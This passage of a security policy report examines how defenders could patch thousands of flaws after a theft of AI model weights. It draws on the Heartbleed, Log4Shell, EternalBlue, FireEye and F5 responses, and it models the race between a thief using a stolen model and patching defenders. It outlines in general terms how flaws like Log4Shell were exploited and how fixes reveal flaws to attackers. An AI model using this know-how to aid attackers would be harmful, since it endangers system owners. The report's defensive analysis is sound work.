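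Defenders in a surge would have the same reason to publish quickly from the start, and they would have to decide whom to tell first for many flaws. Early notice protected the customers of a few very large companies, but the researchers also describe news of the bug spreading privately among insiders before publication. A leaked list of thousands of flaws would be much more valuable than early news of one.

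### How fast websites installed the fix

Two days after disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues began scanning the million most popular websites and random samples of 1% of public internet addresses. They sent each server a malformed heartbeat with a stated length of zero. Fixed servers ignored it, and vulnerable ones returned a few bytes of random padding, so the test read nobody's data.

The scanner also had a defect that made it record a server as safe when a test timed out. The researchers compared two scans of the whole internet and estimated that the defect wrongly marked servers as safe in 6.5% to 10.5% of cases, so the true numbers of vulnerable servers are slightly higher than measured.

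Nobody had scanned for Heartbleed before its disclosure, so the researchers had to estimate how many sites were vulnerable at first. They put the share between 24% and 55% of the popular sites that used encryption. The upper estimate is based on sites that ran affected server software and still supported heartbeats two days after disclosure. The lower estimate is based on sites that, before disclosure, ran affected server software and supported other features introduced in the same version of OpenSSL.

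After 22 hours, all but five of the 100 most popular websites had the fix, and after 48 hours none of the top 500 was vulnerable. Across the whole million, 11.5% of encrypted sites were vulnerable on 9 April and 3.1% on 4 June. Given the range of estimates for how many sites were vulnerable at the start, owners had fixed between half and four fifths of them within two days, and 87% to 94% within eight weeks. In the data Lohn and Jackson used, a typical fix took about 100 days to reach half of the machines.

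Almost all of the improvement came in the first two weeks. Progress then nearly stopped, with hundreds of thousands of machines still vulnerable. Many of those machines fell into two groups.

The first was a small number of hosting companies. Ten networks had 57% of the vulnerable servers on 9 April, but less than 9% of all encrypted servers. When several of these companies patched their machines on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of the whole internet fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. A surge could gain a lot by finding such operators early and calling them.

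The other group was embedded devices such as printers, firewalls, security cameras and a till system for pizza restaurants. The researchers identified 74 kinds of affected device and software package. By 24 April, devices made up 56% of the 588,686 machines still vulnerable. Their administrators probably could not patch many of them, because the manufacturer had not released an update.

### Keys that stayed in use

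If a website's private key might have leaked, its owner had to do more than install the fix, because anyone who had copied the key could still impersonate the site. The owner had to create a new key and get a new certificate, the document in which a trusted company vouches that a key belongs to a website. The owner then had to ask that company to revoke the old certificate so that browsers would stop accepting it.

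Among the popular sites that were vulnerable to Heartbleed on 9 April 2014, about 73% patched within a month but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14% kept the old key, which made the replacement useless, and only 19% revoked the old certificate. So only about 2% of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificate and revoked the old one.

*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), a separate study of the same million sites, found somewhat higher rates of reissue and revocation. Three weeks after disclosure, owners had not reissued over 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked over 87%. The rates are probably higher because of the most careful owners, who had patched before the first scan on 9 April and so do not appear among Durumeric's slow sites. Revocations dropped sharply at weekends, even right after the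 announcement. According to the project's web page, *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014), a fifth of the unrevoked certificates would stay valid for two years or more.

Revocation was expensive for some who tried it. Browsers have to download lists of revoked certificates, and Cloudflare estimated that revoking all its customers' certificates would add about $400,000 a month in network traffic costs. One issuer kept charging its customers for each revocation.

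A surge has a similar last step, looking for intruders who got in before the fix, and the certificate figures suggest that most organisations would skip it. Durumeric and colleagues compared Heartbleed with a 2008 mistake in the Debian operating system that had produced guessable keys. Owners patched Heartbleed faster than they had fixed the Debian keys, but they replaced their certificates more slowly. The researchers suspect this is because Debian's users knew their keys were bad, while Heartbleed's victims knew only that somebody might have stolen theirs. After a theft of weights, administrators would likewise know only that any particular machine might have been broken into.

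### The first attacks

The researchers also searched stored network traffic from three research institutions and from a honeypot, a machine set up to attract attackers. They found no attempt to use Heartbleed before 7 April 2014. The first attempt came from a computer at the University of Latvia, 21 and a half hours after disclosure. By the end of April they had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 computers, although a single service that let people test websites for the flaw made about two thirds of the attempts.

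This is good evidence that nobody was scanning widely for Heartbleed in the months before publication, but weak evidence that no attacker used the flaw against a few chosen targets. The records also have long gaps. The institution with the longest archive has only two months of traffic from 2012 and two from 2013.

### A randomized test of warnings

Three weeks after disclosure, when patching had stalled, Durumeric and colleagues tried emailing the operators whose machines were still vulnerable. They took the vulnerable machines from their scan of 24 April and looked up each network owner's registered email address for abuse complaints. They left out embedded devices, as well as machines registered to Amazon and the European address registry, which don't run those machines. This left a few thousand email addresses.

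They then divided the addresses at random into two groups. Group A received an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to a recovery guide. Group B received the same email on 7 May and served as the comparison until then. The researchers counted an operator as having reacted if at least one machine on its list was no longer vulnerable.

| Time after the first emails | Group A, warned | Group B, not yet warned |
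|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20.6% had reacted | 10.8% had reacted |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After eight days, the warned group was ahead of Group B in patching by 47%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Group B caught up after it was emailed too, and both groups levelled off at about 57% patched within a couple of weeks.

Because the groups were assigned at random, the emails almost certainly caused the difference. The measure is generous, though, since an operator with a thousand vulnerable machines counts as having reacted after fixing one. Even by that measure, more than four in ten operators had not measurably reacted to a personal warning.

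The useful part of the emails was probably the list of machines. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed and had done something about it. Most often they said that they did not control the servers in question or that their own scans had missed them. Most recipients never replied, but 59% of these non-responders had begun patching within three weeks.

Warnings of this kind require testing a stranger's machine from outside without breaking into it, which was possible for Heartbleed. It would not be possible for many of the flaws in a surge, including the Linux kernel flaws that OpenAI found in October 2026, which only someone with an account on the machine can reach. For those, defenders could at best infer the risk from the software version a machine reports.

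### Why Log4j was hard to find

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to write logs, which are running records of what the programs do. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. In 2013 they accepted an outside contributor's feature that let a log entry contain an instruction to look something up on another computer.

The feature worked on any text that reached the log, including text from strangers. For example, a web server often logs the name of each visitor's browser, which the visitor's own computer supplies. The flaw, called Log4Shell, let attackers take control of a machine by replacing that name with a lookup instruction that pointed to their own server. Log4j would then contact that server, download the program it offered and run it.

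Heartbleed was in a library that faced the internet directly, so researchers could scan for it. Log4j was often several layers down in other software. A company might buy a product built with a toolkit that included Log4j, and neither the company nor the product's maker might know. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2022) cites a Google estimate that the flaw affected about 17,000 packages, or 4% of those in the main public store of Java code, either directly or through something they depended on. The average package affects 2%, and the median 0.1%.

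Apache's volunteers give Log4j away and have no customer list, so they couldn't tell anyone where it was installed. A software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software, should have helped. But the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) found no organisation that had used one to locate Log4j. The board, which the US government had recently created to investigate major cyber incidents, heard from nearly 80 organisations and people.

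A machine could also be at risk even if its internet-facing software didn't use Java, because that software might pass the attacker's text to a Java program behind it. Even administrators who found the library usually couldn't replace it themselves and had to wait for the maker of each product to release an update.

### From private report to public attack

The flaw became public before Apache had finished dealing with it. The dates below are from the board's review and from Hiesgen and colleagues.

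| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | A security engineer at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, emails Apache a private report |
| 29–30 November | Apache's developers begin work on a fix, which anyone can read online |
| 1–2 December | Cloudflare and Cisco each see an early attempt to use the flaw |
| 5–6 December | The fix enters Log4j's source code, and a trial version follows |
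| 9 December | A Chinese security firm, BoundaryX, posts about the flaw on the WeChat messaging service |
| 10 December | Apache releases the fix, version 2.15.0, earlier than it had planned |
| 14 December | Version 2.16.0 corrects a second flaw that also let attackers run code |
| 18 December | Version 2.17.0 corrects a flaw that could crash programs |
| 28 December | Version 2.17.1 corrects one more |

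Apache had judged it impractical to keep the flaw secret in such a widely used library. Its developers also work in the open, so the repair was visible for ten days before most users heard about the flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or somebody connected with it, had worked out the flaw from the trial version, but couldn't confirm this. If so, the Log4Shell fix revealed the flaw before anyone could install it. Defenders in a surge would have the same problem with every open-source project that develops in public, and they would do well to agree beforehand on a private way to write and test fixes.

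The attempts on 1 and 2 December do not prove that attackers had the flaw early. The company that saw the earliest activity judged it consistent with somebody testing the Alibaba engineer's own sample. The board reviewed classified and unclassified government information and found no other use of the flaw before 9 December.

According to *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025), a security firm reported a surge of scanning within two hours of the flaw's details appearing on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Within a day, botnets (networks of hijacked machines) were spreading through the flaw. Within five days, Cloudflare was seeing about 400 attempts a second to exploit it.

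Hiesgen and colleagues measured scanning for Log4Shell with network telescopes, which are blocks of unused internet addresses where all incoming traffic is recorded. Scanning peaked about a week after disclosure and fell to a low level by January. Researchers' harmless scans stopped early, but malicious scans continued. Much of the peak came from very few sources. During the biggest spike at the American telescope, one computer in Russia sent 80% of more than 40,000 probes a day.

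Reporting flaws to Chinese vendors would be a further problem for a surge. Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days of discovery. Alibaba told the ministry about Log4Shell on 13 December, 19 days after it told Apache, and news outlets reported that the ministry then suspended a partnership with the company. The ministry didn't answer the board's question about this. If the Chinese state had stolen a model, defenders who privately told a Chinese vendor about a flaw the model had found could be giving the thief a flaw that had no fix. But leaving such vendors out would expose their customers, many of them outside China.

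### CISA's directive and the shared list

When Heartbleed appeared, the US Department of Homeland Security had no statutory power to order other civilian agencies to fix a flaw. Congress granted that power in December 2014 and added emergency directives for urgent threats a year later. The head of CISA, which is part of the department, exercises this power today. By the time Log4Shell appeared in December 2021, CISA could give orders, at least to federal civilian agencies.

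Its first steps, on 10 December, were to publish a warning and add the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which covers flaws with evidence of use in real attacks. Three days later it opened a public list of affected products on GitHub. The Dutch national cyber security centre and the researcher Kevin Beaumont contributed much of the early content, and many other people later submitted additions.

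On 17 December came CISA's *Emergency Directive 22-02 Mitigate Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (2021). By 5 p.m. on 23 December, agencies had to:

1. list every system that accepted data from the internet, including the databases and other programs behind it;
2. check the software on those systems against the shared list, and ask CISA to add any product that was missing;
3. update the affected software, apply a mitigation from CISA's list, or take it off the network;
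4. assume that attackers had already broken into the affected systems, and look for signs of them.

Their six days to act fell in the week before Christmas, and they had until 28 December to report each affected application and what they had done about it.

The directive did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or anyone outside the federal government. CISA (2021) only strongly recommended that other organisations review it. The agency closed the directive in April 2022 and moved what was left to an ordinary standing order.

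The Federal Trade Commission could put pressure on some of the companies that CISA couldn't order to patch. In January 2022 it announced that it would use its full legal authority against firms that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from the flaw. The board heard anecdotal reports that the announcement prompted a lot of patching.

CISA also shared information with companies through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group it had set up a few months earlier with large technology and security firms. Members gave CISA 17 analyses of the threat days before publishing them and exchanged details with officials in shared chat channels. Participants told the board that this was useful, particularly at the start.

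Administrators elsewhere had too much information. Advice came from Apache, vendors, several governments, the press and many people on Twitter, and it changed whenever a new version of Log4j appeared. Some early mitigations proved insufficient, so people who had acted quickly had to redo the work. In a surge, advice on hundreds of flaws would arrive within weeks, and administrators would need one trusted list in order of urgency even more than they did in 2021.

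### What the review board found

One federal cabinet department told the board that it had spent 33,000 hours on Log4j to protect its own networks, equal to about 16 people working full time for a year. Departments and companies that diverted staff this way put off other important work, including fixes for other flaws, and the board heard many reports of exhaustion among defenders.

By July 2022 the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. It also found, somewhat to its surprise, that exploitation had generally been lower than many experts had predicted. Much worse had seemed likely given the figure of 400 attempts a second, though some of those attempts came from researchers and security companies.

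The board did not claim that the response had prevented the damage. It had trouble finding a reliable count of break-ins, because many organisations don't record which flaw an intruder used and few had to report break-ins. Skilled intruders may also have gone unnoticed. According to IBM, CISA alerts list the Log4j flaw as the one Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used most since 2020. The alerts also describe how Iranian hackers got in through an unpatched server, stole credentials and installed tools to keep their access.

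The board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer".

### How much remains

The forecast looks sound so far. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, counts downloads of Log4j from the main public repository of Java code. A few weeks after disclosure, nearly half of them were still vulnerable versions, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. Sonatype put the vulnerable share at 40% in 2022 and 13% almost three years after the discovery, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*.

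In 2025 about 13% of Log4j downloads, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million, were still vulnerable versions, according to Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025). The share was 29% in India and 28% in China, compared with 9% in the United States. Because safe versions had been available for nearly four years, Sonatype mainly blames habit, saying that developers set a version once and never revisit it, or that another library brings in the old Log4j without their noticing.

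Download counts don't measure installations, though some press reports imply they do. One automated build system can download the same file thousands of times, and some of those builds are never exposed to attackers. But a different kind of measurement gives a similar number. Contrast Security, which monitors running programs, found in late 2024 that 12% of Java applications still used vulnerable versions of Log4j, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*.

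Attackers have also kept trying to exploit Log4Shell. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) recorded attempts at a network telescope in India up to October 2025, when its data ends. Over time, the attempts came from a smaller set of recurring computers and were better disguised.

### The two responses compared

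| | Heartbleed | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Time from private report to first fix | 6 days | 16 days, then three more releases in 18 days |
| First attack after publication | 21.5 hours | Scanning within about two hours |
| Early progress | Half to four fifths of affected popular sites fixed after two days | More than half of downloads safe after a few weeks |
| Later progress | 87–94% of affected popular sites fixed after eight weeks | 60% of downloads safe in 2022, 87% in 2025 |
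| What remained | 3.1% of popular encrypted sites after eight weeks, many devices, and most of the exposed certificates | About 12% of Java applications after three years |

The rows on progress measure different things, since Durumeric and colleagues counted fixed websites while Sonatype counted downloads of a component. Scans like those used for Heartbleed could not track Log4j fixes because most copies were invisible from outside. Still, the gap between eight weeks and three years is too large for measurement alone to explain. Heartbleed was mostly a problem for server operators, who could install one package. For Log4Shell, they had to find the library first and then depend on dozens of vendors for fixes.

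### From one famous flaw to thousands

In each emergency, everybody worked on a single flaw that was in the news. After a model theft, defenders would have to get fixes installed for perhaps thousands of flaws that almost nobody had heard of. Whether they could repeat the successes of the two earlier efforts depends on what determines the amount of work.

The patching workload depends on how many products need updating and how often, more than on the number of flaws. An administrator who installs one update to the Linux kernel gets all the fixes in it, whether there are three or three hundred. Most of the 33,000 hours that one department spent on Log4Shell probably went on finding the library, waiting for vendors and redoing work. If the workload grew with the number of flaws, a surge would be unmanageable, because a hundred flaws as time-consuming as Log4Shell would take that department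 3.3 million hours, or about 1,600 people for a year. Defenders could keep the work manageable by combining fixes into a few large releases. Log4j had no such schedule and put out four releases in 18 days, and the board reported "patching fatigue" as a result.

Attention is harder to replace. Administrators patched Heartbleed faster than the 2008 Debian flaw, and its fame seems to have helped, though Durumeric and colleagues found the exact causes hard to pin down. They also wondered whether their warning emails would have worked for a little-known flaw. The fortieth warning in a month would surely have less effect than the first. A public announcement that a state had stolen a dangerous model might restore some urgency, but it would not help a hospital decide which of its 2,000 updates to install that night.

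The two cases are also weak evidence of how defenders would fare against a thief. As far as anyone can tell, attackers learned of both flaws from their publication, and defenders then raced to install fixes for known flaws. A thief with a copy of the model could exploit a flaw for weeks before defenders find it. The small number of major attacks through Log4j is not very reassuring either, because most of the people who rushed to exploit it were scanning the whole internet for easy targets after the alarm had been raised. A state intelligence service would pick its targets and try to leave no trace.

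Machines that never get fixed are a bigger problem in a surge than they were after Heartbleed or Log4Shell. In the earlier example, the thief has found 200 flaws and defenders fix 300, including 60 of his. He can still use 140 flaws on a machine whose owner installs every fix. But each of the other 240 fixes reveals a flaw he had missed. If he works backwards from all of them, he can use 440 flaws on a machine whose owner installs nothing.

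So a patching surge could protect 90% of machines and leave the rest much worse off. The machines left unpatched in 2014 were mostly devices such as firewalls and cameras, and some of the most sensitive targets rely on such old equipment. Defenders could reduce the harm by starting with products that update themselves, and by telling owners of equipment with no update to disconnect it before the fixes for related software come out.

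## Earlier thefts of hacking tools and secret flaw lists

Heartbleed and Log4Shell each began with a report of one flaw. After a model theft, defenders would know that an attacker had a new tool, but they would have to act before they knew which flaws it would be used against. The NSA, the security company FireEye and the network equipment maker F5 all faced a similar problem when their files were stolen. Unlike an AI company, each could search its own copy of the stolen files and list the flaws they would help the thief exploit.

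### The NSA's warning to Microsoft

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Many people believe the group was a front for the Russian government, according to Fortune (2017). The stolen tools included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. It could take over a machine without its user opening a file or typing a password. The NSA had reportedly used it for five years, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*.

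The public record doesn't show when the NSA learned that EternalBlue had been stolen. The agency had a strong hint on 7 January 2017, when the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of dozens of tools, according to an Ars Technica article carried by Packet Storm as *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. On the day the tools were released, the blog emptywheel (2017) calculated that the NSA had had at least 96 days' notice of which files the group might release. The blog argued that an agency with such a list should warn the affected companies, even if it had earlier decided to keep the flaws secret under the government's process for making that decision.

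Microsoft fixed the flaw in March, in bulletin MS17-010. In April the company said that no "individual or organization" had contacted it. A month later the Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. The accounts are hard to reconcile, unless Microsoft was referring only to the published files. The timing fits the Post's account better, because the fix came after the auction notice and before the leak.

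| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | The Shadow Brokers announce the auction | −66 |
| 14 March | Microsoft releases MS17-010 | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

This head start was partly luck. The Shadow Brokers first tried to sell the tools, and in their April post they complained that nobody would pay them to go away, as Fortune (2017) reported. A thief who wanted to break into Windows machines quietly could have used EternalBlue from the day of the theft.

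### Why 59 days were not enough

WannaCry, ransomware that encrypted victims' files and demanded money to unlock them, used EternalBlue to spread by itself from machine to machine. It hit more than 300,000 computers, many of which didn't have the March fix, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. The Hill's *NSA warned Microsoft about vulnerability connected to 'Wanna Cry'* reported that it had spread to at least 150 countries and crippled Britain's hospital system.

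Fifty-nine days is not long by the usual standards of patching. At the patching rate in Lohn and Jackson's data, about a third of machines would have had this fix when WannaCry began, and just over half when NotPetya did. The share was probably higher among home computers that update themselves and lower in hospitals with old equipment.

But the owners of popular websites had fixed Heartbleed much faster. They knew what they were fixing and why, while most Windows administrators had no reason to treat MS17-010 as more urgent than the rest of that month's updates. According to the Ars Technica article, as reposted on Malware News, the NSA officials who warned Microsoft failed to tell the public how severe the flaw was. One person quoted in the article wished that a senior official had said publicly, "This one is very serious, and we need to protect ourselves."

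The US government had some reason to stay silent before 14 April, because a public alarm would have shown every other attacker which of Microsoft's fixes to reverse-engineer. That reason no longer applied once the exploit was on the internet, 28 days before WannaCry. An official alarm would also have meant admitting whose tool it was, which the government still hadn't done in mid-May. The public instead heard Microsoft's statement that it had already fixed the flaws. Fortune reported this as good news for Windows users, but the fix protected only those who had installed it.

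A self-spreading attack can also exploit small gaps in patching. Suppose a hospital has 200 Windows machines and 99% of them have the fix. If the gaps are random, the chance that at least one machine lacks the fix is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. WannaCry could then take over that machine, though not its patched neighbours. NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data, could also spread to patched machines. It collected passwords from each machine it infected and used them to log in to others on the same network.

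Three days after WannaCry began, Fortune (2017) quoted Derek Manky of the security firm Fortinet as saying that WannaCry was probably the worst that would come of the published tools. NotPetya spread six weeks later, when the flaw had been public for months and anyone could install the fix. A passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *FireEye Hacked* (2020) puts the cost of the destructive attacks that North Korea and Russia made with the NSA's tools at more than $10 billion.

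### FireEye publishes its countermeasures

FireEye (2020), by contrast, publicly announced on 8 December that a state-backed attacker had stolen its red-team tools, the software its staff used to imitate attackers when testing customers' defences. The tools ranged from simple scripts to large frameworks for controlling hacked machines. Some were public tools that FireEye had altered to get past basic security software, and it had already released many of the others. None used a zero-day.

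FireEye didn't know whether the thief planned to use the tools or publish them, so it prepared for both. It released detection rules, which let security software recognise a tool by traits such as a sequence of bytes in its files or a pattern in its network traffic. The rules were for free programs that many defenders already ran. FireEye also built the rules into its own products and gave them to partners, including the Department of Homeland Security.

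TechTarget counted more than 300 countermeasures and 16 flaws that FireEye recommended fixing first. Vendors had already released fixes for all 16 flaws, according to FortiGuard Labs' *FireEye Internal Penetration Testing Tools Stolen by Russian Threat Actors (APT29)*. One of those that Radware lists is a Windows flaw from 2014. Defenders could therefore use the list to see which old fixes to check for, and it gave attackers almost no new information.

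CISA had received no reports of malicious use when it issued its alert, which is reprinted in DefendEdge's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), but the alert came out on the day of the announcement and so reveals little about later use. No outbreak like WannaCry followed, though this is weak evidence that the rules worked. According to the passage quoted on Schneier's blog, the NSA's tools were probably more useful than FireEye's, because a government builds its own weapons, while FireEye's tools were essentially copies of malware it had seen in real attacks.

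The theft also led to a larger discovery. Within a week, FireEye reported that attackers had hidden a backdoor (a secret way into a machine) in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' widely used network management program. CISA then issued an emergency directive about Orion. An AI company investigating a theft of weights might likewise find that the thief got in through another company's product, and the same engineers would then be needed for both emergencies.

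### F5's stolen code and flaw list

The F5 theft is the closest of the three to the theft of a model. F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of devices and programs that sit between the internet and an organisation's applications, distribute traffic and control access. In its *Form 8-K* (2025), a report to US securities regulators, F5 said it had learned on 9 August 2025 that a state-backed attacker had long-term access to some of its systems. The attacker had copied parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was still working on. Some of the files also described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment.

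The attackers had links to China and had been inside F5's systems for at least 12 months, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026). They may therefore have known about some of these flaws long before F5 discovered the theft.

US rules normally require a company to disclose a serious breach within days of judging it important to investors, but on 12 September the Justice Department decided that F5 could delay. F5 announced the theft on 15 October and released fixes the same day, as CERT-EU's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in F5 Products* (2025) confirms. By then it had kept the theft from its customers for 67 days. The update covered 44 new flaws, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

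F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), a post by its security chief a week later, said the updates fixed the high-severity flaws in the stolen files. F5 had not seen anyone exploit those flaws and knew of no undisclosed flaw that was critical or would let attackers run their own code on a device. Customers had downloaded the new releases 24,000 times. Lowenstein Sandler counts more than 260,000 F5 systems exposed to the internet, but we can't calculate a patching rate from these two figures, because one download can update many machines and some customers download a release weeks before installing it.

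### Emergency directive 26-01

CISA issued an emergency directive on the day F5 announced the theft. The full text is in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN703* (2025), a notice from the French academic network's security team. Federal civilian agencies had to find all their BIG-IP equipment and software at once, and check whether strangers on the internet could reach any device's management interface, the page an administrator uses to control it. They also had to disconnect internet-facing devices that F5 no longer supported, or explain to CISA why they couldn't. The other steps had deadlines:

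| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Install the latest updates for the main BIG-IP products |
| 29 October | Send CISA a summary of F5 products in use |
| 31 October | Update all other F5 devices |
| 3 December | Send CISA a detailed inventory |
| Within a week of each later release | Install all further F5 updates |

CISA issued the F5 directive in response to a theft, before anyone had reported an attack on the flaws in the stolen files, whereas the Log4j directive responded to attacks already under way. CISA reasoned that someone with the source code could find unknown flaws in it and write exploits for them. The directive therefore also set a deadline for installing later updates, to cover flaws that neither F5 nor CISA had found yet. It is the nearest precedent for an order after a model theft.

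Many federal systems run on cloud providers' computers. *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, told agencies to treat a provider that reported nothing as unaffected. This saved a lot of paperwork, but a provider that had not checked for F5 equipment would also have reported nothing.

There is little public evidence on how well agencies complied. CISA had to report to senior officials on progress and unfinished work by 1 March 2026, but no public version seems to exist. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* lists ten older emergency directives that CISA closed in January 2026, and 26-01 is not among them. CISA may have kept it open because some agencies had work left, or because it wanted the rule for later updates to stay in force.

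### The flaw that F5 underrated

One of the flaws F5 fixed in October 2025, CVE-2025-53521, was in Access Policy Manager (APM), the part of BIG-IP that decides who may log in. F5 had classified it as a denial-of-service flaw, which lets an attacker disrupt a device but not control it. In March 2026, after receiving new information, F5 reclassified it as a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the device without logging in. Its score on the standard 10-point severity scale rose from 7.5 to 9.8, and attackers were already using it.

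The October fix had worked against the flaw from the start, so customers who installed it promptly may have avoided the attacks. But security expert Harris told Cyber Daily that the original label had not suggested urgency and that many administrators probably did not rush to install the fix. F5 hasn't said when the attacks began, so some devices may have been compromised before their owners installed it.

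CISA gave federal agencies three days to respond, until 30 March. Agencies that had met the October deadlines already had the fix, but the directive had let them keep to their ordinary update schedule for any device whose management interface was reachable only from a separate, protected network. That precaution does not stop attacks on CVE-2025-53521, which arrive in the ordinary traffic the device handles. An agency could therefore have followed the directive exactly and still had vulnerable devices months later.

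Beazley Security infers in *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* that attackers used the stolen data to build the exploit. That is plausible, but F5 has not publicly confirmed it, and F5 didn't say in its October statements which of the 44 flaws were in the stolen files. Someone without the stolen data could also have compared the fixed version with the old one and noticed what F5 had missed, and they had more than five months to do it.

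Cleaning up a compromised system took more than installing F5's update. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised customers to isolate affected systems and replace them with new ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Immediate Patching of F5 BIG-IP Bug*. Customers who couldn't investigate fully were to erase the old system and rebuild it. F5 warned that backups from a compromised device could contain malware. In September, Ankura (2026) described malware that researchers at Sophos think attackers installed after using the BIG-IP flaw. It adds a backdoor to the device's web scripts in memory, so the script files on disk stay unchanged. A separate installer, which the researchers have not identified, alters the web server program on disk and lets the malware survive upgrades.

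The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable machines, counted more than 14,000 exposed APM systems in April, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Systems Exposed Online* (2026). By September, Ankura reported that 795 were still vulnerable. If both figures count only vulnerable systems, the number fell by about 94% in five months. ThaiCERT describes all 14,000 as vulnerable, but the scan may have included systems that were already fixed, in which case the drop was smaller.

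On 22 September 2026 CISA added another APM flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a zero-day that let strangers run code on devices set up to issue login tokens to other applications. CESNET's *F5 BIG-IP opravuje aktivně zneužívanou zranitelnost*, a Czech security notice, lists 17.1.3 and 17.5.1.3 among the affected versions. F5 had told customers to install both releases after the theft. SC Media's *F5 patches critical zero-day flaw exploited in BIG-IP APM* says the attackers are unknown and mentions the 2025 theft without linking the two. Someone could have found the flaw by reading the stolen code, as CISA had warned, or without ever seeing it, and outsiders cannot tell which happened.

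### What changes when the thief has a model

In the mathematical models, defenders win the race if D + F < H + A. When a thief steals a finished exploit rather than a model, A is zero because he has nothing left to find or write. The defenders' search time D is also zero because the owner already has the exploit. The defenders therefore win only if the fixing time F is shorter than the head start H, so the fix must be on the machine before the thief decides to strike.

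When a thief steals a model, D and A are both above zero. This helps the defenders at first because the thief has to search for flaws before attacking, whereas the Shadow Brokers had a working exploit from the start.

Stealing a model gives a thief an advantage later, once the defenders start patching. If he steals a list of 200 flaws, the defenders have the same list, and if they can fix 300 flaws, they fix all 200 and leave him nothing to use against an updated machine. If he steals a model instead and finds 200 flaws with it, he keeps 92 even at 90% overlap, as in the earlier example, because the defenders don't know which of the flaws they found are also on his list, so they can't fix those first.

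A stolen list also can't grow. If the thief with the model finds another 20 flaws a week, and the defenders keep finding and fixing the same proportions, he gains about nine usable flaws a week. After ten weeks he has about 184, twice as many as after the first wave. If the defenders stop after the first wave, he has 292 by that point. These figures assume that nobody else finds his flaws, but any steady rate of discovery would keep adding to his supply.

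The NSA, FireEye and F5 could also tell when they had finished looking for flaws. Once a vendor had fixed the last flaw on the list, the remaining work was to install the fixes and find past intrusions. Defenders against a stolen model would never reach that point. They could run the original model on the fixed software until it stopped finding flaws, but curl's experience with Anthropic's scans shows that a clean result doesn't prove much. Their list of the flaws the thief has found would be an estimate, and it would become less complete as the thief kept searching.

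F5's stolen source code falls between the two. The thief can use it to look for new flaws indefinitely, but only in F5's products, so F5 could concentrate its own search there. After the theft, F5 hired outside reviewers and announced a program to pay people who report flaws. A thief with a model can search any software he can get a copy of. CISA's order covered one manufacturer's equipment, and an equivalent order after a model theft would have to cover most of what an agency runs.

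Even with a complete list of flaws, defenders still have to judge correctly how serious each one is. F5 fixed CVE-2025-53521 in October but rated its severity too low for many customers to patch it quickly. In a surge, defenders would have to rate thousands of flaws in a short time, and attackers can need only one underrated flaw to break in.

### Methods that still work

An AI company may also hold a list of specific flaws, such as the confirmed ones that Anthropic has not yet had the capacity to report. A thief who copied such a list along with the weights could start writing exploits without first searching for flaws. The owner should immediately report every flaw on the list and ask maintainers to fix those first, because they would be the only flaws defenders could be sure the thief knew about.

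Private warning worked for Microsoft, which had a fix (MS17-010) ready a month before EternalBlue became public. But that warning covered one flaw and went to one large company. After a model theft, the owner would have to warn thousands of vendors and volunteers, and some of them would tell others. The warning should at least help vendors tell customers how urgent an update is, which didn't happen with MS17-010. A vendor can say "install this within a week" without describing the flaw.

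F5 also showed that a company can prepare many fixes in secret and release them together. Customers then install one large update instead of many small ones, and attackers can't study the first fix while the rest are unfinished. But finished fixes have to wait. If F5's engineers had completed theirs at an even pace over the 67 days, the average fix would have waited about a month. F5 could accept that delay because it had seen no attacks. In a surge, vendors would keep needing new fixes, so they would have to release them in regular batches.

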